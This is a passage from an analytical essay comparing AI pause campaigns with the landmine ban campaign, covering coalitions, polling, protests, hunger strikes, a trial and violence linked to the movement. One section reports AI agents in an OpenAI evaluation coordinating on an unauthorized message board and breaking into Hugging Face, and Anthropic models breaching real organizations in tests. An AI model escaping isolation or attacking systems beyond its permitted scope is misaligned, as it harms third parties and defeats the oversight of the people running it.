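Above all, pause groups lack a study like Blagden's. He could plausibly argue that armies would lose little by giving up mines, but nobody can say the same of frontier AI, which is useful to almost everyone. The nearest equivalent would be an argument that superintelligence would be useless to its owner because the owner could not control it. That argument might persuade a defence ministry if it came from people the ministry trusted. Blagden had the support of generals, though none from the United States or China. A pause group would need senior officers and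 former AI laboratory researchers from both countries.

### Pressure on laboratory staff and investors

The protesters outside Anthropic also appealed to individual consciences. They wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to a pause. Guido Reichstadter, who had earlier gone on hunger strike there, told Futurism that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives".

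Staff are a sensible target because laboratories compete hard for a small number of skilled people. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used the company's software to help the Pentagon analyse drone video. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in 2025.

Shaming works badly on people who think they are already doing the right thing. Many researchers at Anthropic and its rivals share the protesters' fear but argue that someone will build these systems anyway, so it should be someone careful. Mine manufacturers never claimed to make mines to protect people from mines made by others. Pause groups have to rebut the researchers' argument before accusations of recklessness can work, and they have not persuaded most of the people who make it.

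Accusing individuals can also split a campaign, as it did when PauseAI withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US partly over attacks on people's character. A safer approach would be to make it easy for people to leave their jobs. An engineer has more reason to listen if she is told that her work is dangerous and that a respectable job is waiting elsewhere than if she is called a murderer.

Pause groups can expect less help from investors. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reports that ICAN's research into companies investing in nuclear weapons production inspired local protests, and pause groups could publish similar lists for AI. But Norway's fund could drop a Singaporean mine maker at negligible loss, whereas Microsoft and Nvidia are among its largest holdings. Anyone with an ordinary pension probably owns some of both companies too. A campaign could more realistically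 ask shareholders to vote for disclosure of dangerous research than to sell.

### What the polls ask

Polls suggest that the public already sides with the pause groups. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

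The 64% combines people who would forbid superhuman AI forever with people who would allow it once it passed a test. The second group might be satisfied by a test that PauseAI would consider worthless. "Until it is proven safe" is also an easy phrase to agree with, just as most people would agree that a bridge should not open until engineers have checked it. The answers show that few Americans want companies to go ahead without any check, but they are weaker evidence of how much people would give up to stop them.

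Support for an AI pause depends somewhat on how the question is worded. After the 2023 letter, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause using several framings, and between 58% and 61% supported it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked a similar question in more neutral words and found that supporters still outnumbered opponents, 51% to 25%.

Horowitz's experiments suggest a harder test, which is to ask the same people whether they would support a halt if China were about to build superintelligence first. His respondents became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they heard that others were doing so, and people may well react the same way to superintelligence. Pause groups partly answer this worry by demanding that every country stop together. A pollster should therefore ask about a halt that the United States and China can both verify and, separately, about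 one that only the United States observes. Treating the two as the same demand would overstate or understate support.

### A product with more than a billion users

Critics of the whole approach argue that nobody can stigmatize a product that more than a billion people use. The public had no attachment to landmines, but people ask chatbots for recipes, medical advice and help with homework. These users, the critics say, will not believe that chatbots belong in the same category as nerve gas.

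A product can be stigmatized even when many people use it. More than a billion people use tobacco, and campaigners made smoking disreputable in many countries while millions of voters there still smoked. But this took decades and led mainly to taxes, warnings and smoke-free buildings, and cigarettes are still on sale. If AI followed the same course, companies would face more rules but keep training larger models.

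Pause groups reply that their target is superintelligence, or the race to build it, rather than chatbots. Human cloning gives this reply some support, because the public evidently can stigmatize a particular result without rejecting the science behind it. Britain bans placing a cloned human embryo in a womb but can license scientists to clone embryos for research. Most people there can disapprove of the first and accept the second, although the laboratory techniques overlap.

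But cloning a baby is a distinct event that requires someone to decide to implant the embryo, whereas AI companies reach greater capability through a series of products, each a bit better than the last, and customers like the improvements. A person can sincerely oppose superintelligence and still be pleased with every upgrade that leads towards it. MIRI's proposed limit on training would make this conflict obvious, because it would forbid new training runs of the size behind today's chatbots.

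Attacking the race avoids part of this problem because it condemns companies' behavior rather than their product, much as people can use a car and still despise street racing. But a chief executive can easily deplore the race, blame his rivals for it and carry on. Campaigners would need to name a particular act that a decent company would refuse to commit. Trazzi has suggested building AI that can automate AI research. No customer needs a chatbot to do that, and a company's own staff would know whether they were working on it. This is probably the best available target for stigma, although the same coding skills that speed up AI research also sell well to ordinary software companies.

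A consumer boycott fits much less well. Members of QuitGPT joined the march in March, but people who give up ChatGPT can immediately switch to another company's chatbot, so a boycott may punish OpenAI without slowing AI development.

### The missing victims

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI security evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations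 during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents help pause groups with the weakest part of their story. Before 2026 they had to ask people to imagine AI systems that escaped their makers' control and worked together against outsiders, but now they can describe an actual case. They still cannot introduce anyone it injured. The victims were organizations with security teams, and a breached server gives campaigners nothing like the photograph of a child learning to walk on a prosthetic leg.

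A frightening accident can change opinion without killing anyone. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had no detectable effect on public health, yet it hardened American opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter regulation. Utilities had already begun cancelling reactors because of their cost, so the accident only partly explains the industry's decline. People also associated radiation with cancer and Hiroshima before the accident. A break-in by AI agents has no such associations, and most people will probably see it as just another hack.

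Bereaved families have already testified about AI before a US Senate subcommittee. In September 2025 it heard from parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Their testimony was personal and specific, like that of landmine survivors, and companies responded. Within weeks Character.AI, which one of the families had sued, announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

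But the parents were asking for safer products for children, not a pause. Pause groups would be misusing their grief if they presented these deaths as evidence about extinction risk. Victims of military AI would raise a similar difficulty. Futurism reports that Claude is already picking strike targets for the US military. If one of those strikes killed civilians, the survivors would have a strong case for keeping such models out of targeting, but a much weaker one for stopping the next training run.

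## Building a coalition of organizations

The landmine campaign's allies wanted different things too. Doctors needed money for artificial limbs, deminers needed money to clear fields, and human rights lawyers wanted a treaty. But a ban helped all of them, because every newly laid mine could mean another patient and another field to clear. According to Collins (1998), in *The Ottawa Process*, Canada's foreign minister André Ouellet thought it was futile for donors to pay for demining while armies went on laying mines.

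Many people have complaints about AI, but halting the training of larger models would resolve only some of those complaints. This makes it harder for pause groups to build a coalition like the one against landmines.

### How the landmine coalition grew

The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the German medical charity Medico International started the landmine campaign in November 1991, according to RFE/RL's *Nobel Peace Prize Awarded To Landmine Group* (1997). Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and Physicians for Human Rights joined them for the formal launch in October 1992. The six jointly called for an end to the use, production, trade and stockpiling of antipersonnel mines, as Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* records. None of them was particularly large, wealthy or well known, according to The Chronicle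 of Philanthropy's *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger*.

Five years later the campaign had more than 1,000 member organizations, according to both Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Convention and the Nobel Prize* (1998) and the history written for the Nobel award, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, which adds that they came from over 60 countries. A 1999 report published by Human Rights Watch put the membership at over 1,400 organizations in 90 countries, but in September of that year Williams wrote of over 1,200 in 80. She may have been using an older number. Today ICBL claims only "hundreds of organizations". These totals are a poor measure of the campaign's strength, because a student group and Human Rights Watch each count as one member.

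Members of the landmine campaign jointly asked for more money to clear mines and help victims, in addition to the ban for which the campaign is remembered. A demining charity could therefore support the campaign without neglecting its ordinary work.

The members chose not to have a central office because, Williams explained, one might have tempted them to leave the work to its staff. They met regularly to agree on a strategy and the next few achievable steps, and each national campaign chose the methods that suited its own politics. The six founders formed a steering committee in 1993. In 1996 and 1997 it added national campaigns from Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa, along with Sweden's Save the Children, so people from mined countries helped to run the campaign. Williams thought e-mail got too much credit for the campaign's coordination. For years she relied on the telephone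 and the fax machine, which was new enough that people answered a fax faster than a letter.

Most members contributed what they already knew how to do:

- **Medical groups** documented injuries. Physicians for Human Rights had studied mine casualties in Cambodia with Human Rights Watch before the campaign existed.
- **Deminers** could describe what mines did to farmland because they worked in it every day.
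- **Veterans** could speak to soldiers. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation sponsored an open letter to President Clinton in the New York Times, signed by 15 retired military figures, according to Faure-Brac, in *ICBL (1999) Report by Human Rights Watch*.
- **Human rights lawyers** worked on the treaty and its wording.

The campaign formalized this division of work only in February 1998, after governments had signed the treaty. Human Rights Watch chaired a working group on the treaty, demining organizations ran another on clearance, and the Landmine Survivors Network chaired a third on help for victims. The deminers soon asked everyone to stop quoting misleading totals of buried mines and instead cite the square metres of land that people could not use. Without the deminers, lawyers and publicists might have kept repeating the misleading totals for years.

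Members were much less free to change the demand. In the summer of 1997, the United States wanted to keep its mines in Korea, and Collins writes that the question threatened to divide the coalition. A Canadian official told Mines Action Canada, the national campaign, that he could perhaps understand an exception. The campaign's coordinator, Celina Tuttle, replied, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!" Mines Action Canada warned its members that somebody might try to gut the treaty, and the final text contained no exception for Korea. Campaigners could defend this demand easily because any exception clearly broke it. A pause would have exceptions from the start, and allies could argue about each one. Even MIRI's strict draft allows medical and safety research.

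### Gatekeepers and autonomous weapons

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who surveyed Americans about killer robots, has also studied why campaigners take up some weapons and ignore others. She argues in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that the choice depends heavily on a few gatekeepers, large and trusted NGOs whose adoption of an issue leads others to take it up. Smaller groups, donors and diplomats look to them to learn which problems are serious. Gatekeepers consider the harm, but also whether the issue fits their mandate, whether another group is already handling it, and how their partners would react, so a terrible problem can go without a campaign for years.

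Autonomous weapons are one of her cases. In 2009 a few specialists, among them the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and called for limits on armed robots. They knew the subject well, but most large NGOs thought it sounded like science fiction, and the specialists waited three years for a campaign. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban. Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in April 2013, and by the end of that year CCW members had agreed to discuss the weapons at the UN.

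The timing fits Carpenter's argument but does not prove it. The report came out before the campaign launched, but NGOs had already decided to campaign. They had met in New York in October 2012, a month before the report, to form the coalition. Drone strikes were also in the news, and the Pentagon issued a policy on autonomous weapons in the same week as the report. Human Rights Watch may have joined partly because it expected the issue to become prominent.

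*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) credits AI researchers with a key role in persuading arms control NGOs to adopt the issue and in the UN talks that followed. By 2020, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons. Diplomats could dismiss an NGO's description of what software might do more easily than a roboticist's.

The landmine campaign is harder to explain with the theory, since the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes its founders as small and obscure. But Carpenter measures an organization's importance by its connections more than its wealth, and Human Rights Watch was well connected. The ICRC, an obvious gatekeeper on the laws of war, also called for a ban in 1994, two years after the campaign's launch, so a gatekeeper's support can come late. It is difficult to think of a successful weapons ban that never gained such support.

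Stop Killer Robots copied much of the landmine campaign's structure. Its early leaders included Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Sharkey's committee, Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, which Jody Williams chaired. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked with Williams on the draft Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in 1997. By its own count, the coalition now has more than 250 member organizations in about 70 countries. The landmine campaign had about four times as many organizations when it won.

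Campaigns in this field are short of money. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reports that funding for humanitarian groups worldwide fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025. Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International) told the clinic that it could no longer do its research, travel as it wanted or bring survivors to conferences. Campaigners also find it harder to get US visas and passes to UN meetings. The clinic suggests that campaigns share communications and finance staff and split the cost of trips to the UN. Elizabeth Minor of Stop Killer Robots thinks shrinking budgets are a reason to work with other movements, and the clinic suggests racial justice and environmental groups.

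Stop Killer Robots may have good reason not to partner with pause groups. It has spent years narrowing its demand to something most governments can accept, and many of those governments want their own AI industries. If it also asked them to stop training large models, it could lose their support and gain only a few thousand volunteers.

### Who has endorsed a pause

No major human rights or humanitarian organization appears to have endorsed a general pause on frontier AI. Beatrice Fihn and Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closer by signing the 2025 superintelligence statement, but their signatures do not commit any organization to spend money or staff time on the issue.

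Carpenter's criteria suggest why. The ICRC's mandate concerns armed conflict, so it doesn't cover a language model used in an office. Human Rights Watch mostly investigates past abuses by interviewing victims. It made an exception for killer robots, but in that case it could appeal to the laws of war, and no comparable body of law limits the size of a training run. Many human rights staff also work with researchers who study surveillance and biased software. Some of those researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction, so an organization that endorsed a pause would be taking sides against its own partners.

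Pause groups may also lose support because of who is asking. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, who is sympathetic to PauseAI, noted that the Future of Life Institute won far more support for its statement than PauseAI gets for a similar demand. He wondered whether people agree with a pause but do not want to be associated with PauseAI. Gatekeeper theory would predict something like this, because people judge an unfamiliar demand partly by the reputation of whoever makes it. PauseAI answers that signatures are shallow support and that it is building deeper support. It may be right, but Sharkey's committee was also deeply committed in 2009, and it got a campaign only when better-known organizations joined.

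The right gatekeeper for AI may be a national trade union or a large church rather than a human rights group. PauseAI believes politicians will act when they see organized voters, and such a union or church can reach more voters than Human Rights Watch can.

### PauseAI's federation

PauseAI has chapters in more than 15 countries. Like the landmine campaign's national groups, each chapter plans most of its own work, but all the chapters are branches of one young organization. When the Cambodian campaign joined the landmine campaign's steering committee, it brought people who already knew the country's minefields and politicians, while a new PauseAI chapter often begins with one volunteer who has no organizing experience.

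The federation can help that volunteer. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia spent about six hours writing a first e-mail to a politician, then met a staff member who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. New volunteers there now get sample e-mails, and someone experienced can join them at their first meeting. One volunteer in Tasmania was offered a meeting after sending a single letter.

In return, chapters accept more central control than landmine campaigners did. Every chapter adopts PauseAI's values, mission, public positions and code of conduct, which it can add to but not contradict. Local groups pass press enquiries up to the national chapter, which refers the important ones to the global communications director. The global organization can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. PauseAI has also been taking ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts,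 though it had not finished by mid-2026.

| | Landmine campaign | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Existing, independent NGOs | New chapters of one organization |
| Central staff before the treaty | A coordinator, no central office | A small paid executive team |
| Choice of methods | Left to each member | Left to chapters, within a code of conduct |
| Control over the message | Persuasion among members | Shared documents and a revocable licence |
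| Money | Members paid for their own work | Mostly central until 2026, now increasingly raised by chapters |

PauseAI has good reason to want this control over its chapters. Anything one chapter does reflects on all the others, whereas a demining charity that embarrassed the landmine campaign did so mainly under its own name. PauseAI does not have this control over PauseAI US, which still uses the name despite losing PauseAI's endorsement. However, central control cannot give a volunteer reading from approved talking points the independent standing that made retired generals and deminers persuasive in the landmine campaign.

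PauseAI also has very little money. It says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023. That averages about $13,000 per country per year over three years and 15 countries, though the British chapter alone costs around £100,000 a year. The chapter has achieved an impressive amount for that money, running two international conferences and persuading more than 60 British politicians to sign an open letter criticizing Google DeepMind.

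In mid-2026 PauseAI warned that its funds would run out in October, then reported a donation that should last another two months. It had stopped guaranteeing the British chapter's costs beyond June, and the chapter's appeal had raised about £5,000 by then. If central funds run out, PauseAI plans to rely on volunteers again. The Australian chapter says it could continue because it does not depend on central funds.

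A similar failure would have hurt the landmine campaign less. If one of its six founding organizations had closed in 1995, the other five would still have had their offices, donors and field staff. PauseAI could gain some of this resilience by recruiting existing organizations, even if they never adopt its name.

### The London march and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

PauseAI tried to build a coalition in London in February 2026, when it marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies on AI. About 300 people marched, and PauseAI's British chapter says the two groups brought roughly equal numbers. Transformer reported that Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, also supported the march.

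The speakers had little in common. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", told Transformer that companies were scraping their work and replacing them.

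Marchers then sat down in small groups to discuss their fears. PauseAI later wrote that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". One attendee disputes this. He says the organizers had made a pause the official demand before the march, each table only listed its worries, and the people who mentioned extinction already believed it was a risk. He also complained that one PauseAI speaker never mentioned extinction, although Transformer heard others from the group do so. The march showed that the two camps can cooperate for an afternoon, but it is poor evidence that either converted the other.

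The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 had a broader range of signatories, including unions, churches and people who are normally political opponents. PauseAI lacks organizations like these unions and churches, which have members, buildings and long experience of dealing with governments. Politicians also find it harder to dismiss a demand made jointly by the left and the right than one made by either side alone.

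But joint declarations require little of those who sign them. Members of the landmine coalition had to find work to do and attended meetings that ended with a plan. A union can sign a declaration and then spend the rest of the year working on pay. Pause groups would learn more about the signatories' commitment by asking for something that takes money or effort, such as a paid organizer or, from a union, a question to every candidate it endorses.

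### Present harms and extinction

Campaigners have argued about priorities since the first pause letter in March 2023. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied within days. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing bias. On this view, warnings of extinction draw lawmakers' attention away from people AI is hurting today.

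People worried about extinction argue that a future catastrophe would hurt everyone and that nobody could repair it. They also worry that a broad movement will forget the reason for a pause. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. His chapter tries to bring every conversation with a politician back to extinction.

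Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms. In their experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, at least for ordinary readers. The experiments didn't test how a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill would choose.

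The quarrel is therefore less about attention than about what each ally would get from a pause. The landmine coalition worked because its three demands helped one another. With AI this varies a great deal:

- People who live near planned data centres could benefit directly, since companies would need fewer of them if they stopped training larger models. They would still need many to run the models they have.
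- An illustrator would gain little, because existing models have already learned from her work. She needs payment or a say over how companies use it.
- A union might want a pause to protect jobs, but could settle for guarantees from employers and drop out.

Pause groups could follow the landmine campaign and adopt a platform with two or three demands, such as a halt to larger training runs, payment for artists, and limits on chatbots for children. Each ally would then have a reason to stay, but governments might grant the easier demands and ignore the pause. The landmine campaign faced the same risk, since governments could have paid for more clearance and kept their mines. It avoided this by refusing to treat clearance as a substitute for the ban. Before sharing a platform, pause groups would need to agree explicitly that no other demand could replace the pause.

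Autonomous weapons may be the easiest common ground. Research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer, found that this issue is the most likely to make the public view AI as a threat, and PauseAI's organizing director, Irina Tavera, spoke about it at the march. A newcomer who objects to software choosing whom to kill already accepts that some uses of AI should be illegal. But as with governments, this is a much weaker position than opposing the next chatbot.

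### The value of insiders

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* gave the campaign for a slowdown support from inside the AI industry. Insiders are valuable allies because companies need them and cannot easily accuse them of misunderstanding the technology. They also know which projects are under way.

According to Belfield, AI workers have succeeded in the past because they broadly agreed with one another and were hard for employers to replace. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, made the second point when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disliked what a company was doing. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a laboratory it had opened with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven that spring also succeeded.

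Employees are less well placed to win a pause than they were to end Google's military contract in 2018. Researchers at the leading AI companies disagree about whether stopping would make the world safer, and those who want a pause are asking for much more than the Google protesters did. Google could drop one contract and remain the same business, but OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build better models. If AI systems take over more of the research, staff who threaten to leave will also have less leverage each year, which gives them a reason to use it soon.

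A letter is also weaker than a boycott. The researchers who boycotted KAIST said what they would stop doing and what would make them start again, while employees who ask for slower development can keep working at the same speed. *Pacing the Frontier* would put more pressure on the companies if its signatories refused to help automate AI research, the work Trazzi objects to, until outsiders had checked the safeguards.

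The word "pacing" could also cause trouble, because a company can support a slower race without agreeing to stop, and may even profit if the rules slow its competitors more. Some critics of the pause movement expect companies to set up an industry body, get it a role in deciding who may train large models, and exempt their own work as safety research. PauseAI takes this seriously. When a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague from another chapter who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing.

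Landmine campaigners had insiders too, though theirs worked in government. Collins describes how Robert Lawson, an official in Canada's foreign ministry, faxed Mines Action Canada the transcript in which Ouellet gave his "personal view" that mines should be banned everywhere. The group flooded the minister's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy, which made it awkward for anyone to say the policy had not changed. Pause groups could treat *Pacing the Frontier* the same way, by publicly thanking the signatories and asking their employers when the slowdown will begin.

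Mines Action Canada still criticized its government publicly despite this friendship. Its chair, Valerie Warmington, sat on Canada's official delegation at the final negotiations in Oslo. When Canada supported giving extra time to the United States, which the campaign suspected of trying to weaken the treaty, she alerted her colleagues in Ottawa, and they issued a press release accusing their own government of selling out.

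## Protest, disruption and public pressure

The landmine campaign mostly put pressure on governments without holding marches. Mines Action Canada, for example, attacked its government in a press release. Campaigners followed diplomats from one conference to the next, and usually sought public attention with events that a small group could organize. In 1995 Handicap International asked Parisians to throw shoes onto a heap on behalf of people who had lost a leg. The same year, campaigners brought petitions with more than a million signatures to the CCW conference in Vienna. Stop Killer Robots launched in London in 2013 with a friendly robot outside Parliament.

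The movement against nuclear weapons did hold mass protests, including one in New York in June 1982 where about a million people demanded a freeze and disarmament. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) later won a treaty banning the weapons without protests of that size.

Pause groups seem to depend on street protest more than the landmine campaign did, although nobody appears to have counted the protests. Part of the reason is that landmine campaigners could attend negotiations and talk to delegates informally. No government has convened talks on an AI pause, so pause groups often protest outside AI companies' offices instead. They also lobby. In April 2026, PauseAI US combined a demonstration on Capitol Hill with meetings with members of Congress, according to Fortune.

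### What PauseAI expects from a protest

PauseAI holds protests mainly to show politicians how many voters care and how much. It takes its idea of what impresses politicians from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that a movement has to display four qualities:

- Worthiness, for instance by marching soberly or having clergy and veterans in the crowd.
- Unity, by carrying the same banners and making the same demand.
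- Numbers, which can be signatures or letters as well as people in the street.
- Commitment, by turning out in the rain or risking arrest.

Tilly once suggested multiplying a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment together, so that a movement with none of one quality would have no strength. PauseAI uses his model to defend badly written letters. It argues that a politician's office notices how many people took the trouble to write and cares less about how well they wrote.

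Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when the whole market falls keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. A politician who speaks up early about AI takes the same risk as the manager who bets alone, and a visible crowd of supporters reduces it. Granovetter's arithmetic for rioters applies to politicians in the same way.

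PauseAI also borrows four activist roles from Bill Moyer, an American organizer who thought a movement stalls when one of them is missing. Citizens make a concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance, and change agents organize the public. PauseAI counts scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton as citizens, ControlAI and MIRI as reformers, and itself as a change agent. It expects people to mistake it for a rebel because it marches, so it tries to make its protests look mainstream.

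According to Commons Library's *Exploring Social Movement Frameworks*, Moyer drew his framework from experience of many movements, and it concerns change in liberal democracies. It is of little use for influencing the Chinese government. If Moyer was right, PauseAI needs rebels, but it forbids its members to break the law and refuses to ally with groups whose tactics it thinks would damage the cause.

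PauseAI takes its theory of timing from Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when a sudden event brings crowds into a movement that has already prepared for them. PauseAI thinks a pause will almost certainly need such a moment.

### Turnout since 2024

Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that by May 2024 people had protested in 13 countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. That was a wide spread for a movement barely a year old, but turnout could be small. PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people.

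About 300 people came to the London march that PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized in February 2026. Pull the Plug counted 500 attendees over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British chapter, told Transformer that the march would be "tiny compared to what comes next".

In March, nearly 200 people joined a Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco that Trazzi called the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism. He returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November, a few days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, to demand a treaty between the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, drawing on AFP, put the crowd at around 150, while HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* put it at around 100. Stop the AI Race had announced rallies for the occasion in about 20 cities, including Paris, Montreal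 and Berlin. Later that month, PauseAI's British chapter marched in London again with "hundreds" of people, according to Yeni Şafak.

London's turnout grew perhaps tenfold in eight months but has shown no sign of similar growth since. San Francisco's fell slightly between March and November, although organizers spread their effort over 20 cities and may have reached more people in total. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November rally, admitted that people might hear the movement as a whisper.

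These crowds are very small for a cause that most Americans support in polls. One reason, according to Holly Elmore, is that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). In Tilly's terms, pause groups have plenty of commitment but very low numbers.

We have good evidence that the size of a protest matters. On 15 April 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Four economists later compared places where it rained that day with places where it didn't, because rain kept people at home but was unrelated to local politics. In the dry places, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. But hundreds of thousands of people attended those rallies, and they had an established party to vote for.

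### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He delivered a letter to Dario Amodei's desk asking him to stop developing frontier AI, and said he would stay until the company addressed his concerns (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). The strike lasted 30 days, during which he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Trazzi joined the protest a few days later with a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. After attending a small PauseAI protest, Trazzi had concluded that a company feels pressure only when somebody comes back every day and is "actually being annoying".

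Reichstadter was asking Amodei to give up his company's main business while its rivals carried on. Trazzi asked for much less. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped. Google would have given up nothing by saying this unless its rivals agreed. The statement would also have shown that at least one laboratory was willing to stop if the others did, which is useful to know if each company is waiting for another to stop first.

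Neither company responded, according to Morgan, though *Business Insider* and *The Verge* covered the strikes. Trazzi took inspiration from Gandhi, but Gandhi was famous before he fasted, and British officials feared what would happen in India if he died. Almost nobody had heard of Reichstadter or Trazzi. Their strikes may have helped the movement more than they advanced their demand, since Trazzi went on to lead Stop the AI Race.

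### The OpenAI blockade and the trial

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on a public sidewalk a few feet away, but prosecutors said they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Officers then cut the chain and cited the protesters.

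Stop AI wanted the trial over its blockade as well as the blockade itself. In November 2025 an investigator for its defence walked on stage during a public talk by Sam Altman and handed him a subpoena. The group said the trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people considered whether AI threatened humanity with extinction.

The case reached a jury in 2026, with Wynd Kaufmyn as the defendant. She pleaded necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher behind *Slaughterbots*, testified for her, but the jury rejected the defence and convicted her on all four counts. Courts generally expect a necessity defendant to show that the danger was close and that no lawful alternative existed. The first requirement was hard to meet because the feared catastrophe had no known date, and the second because she could have protested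 lawfully on the sidewalk.

The judge then dismissed the business interference charge on free speech grounds and sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. About 20 supporters came to hear her announce the outcome outside City Hall. Stop AI is one of the more confrontational groups in the movement, but she said it was already shifting its attention from the companies to lobbying the city's legislators.

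Supporters describe Kaufmyn as the first person jailed for protesting against AI. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes one of them, the AI researcher David Krueger, as saying she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Local activists were already preparing a bus boycott when police arrested Parks in 1955, and some 40,000 Black residents of Montgomery joined it within days. Kaufmyn had no comparable organization supporting her when she went to jail.

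### Violence linked to the movement

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, another leader of the group, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Morgan links the dispute to Hall's decision to talk less about extinction because he thought the subject made people shut down. According to Fortune, Kirchner was still missing the following April, and Stop AI said it had removed him from the group.

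Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, and security staff put out the fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

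Moreno-Gama had contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI, but both say that he was never a member:

- He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that none explicitly called for violence and that it flagged one as ambiguous.
- In December 2025 he wrote there that midnight was near and that it was "time to actually act". A moderator replied that the server banned people who called for violence, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).
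- He asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

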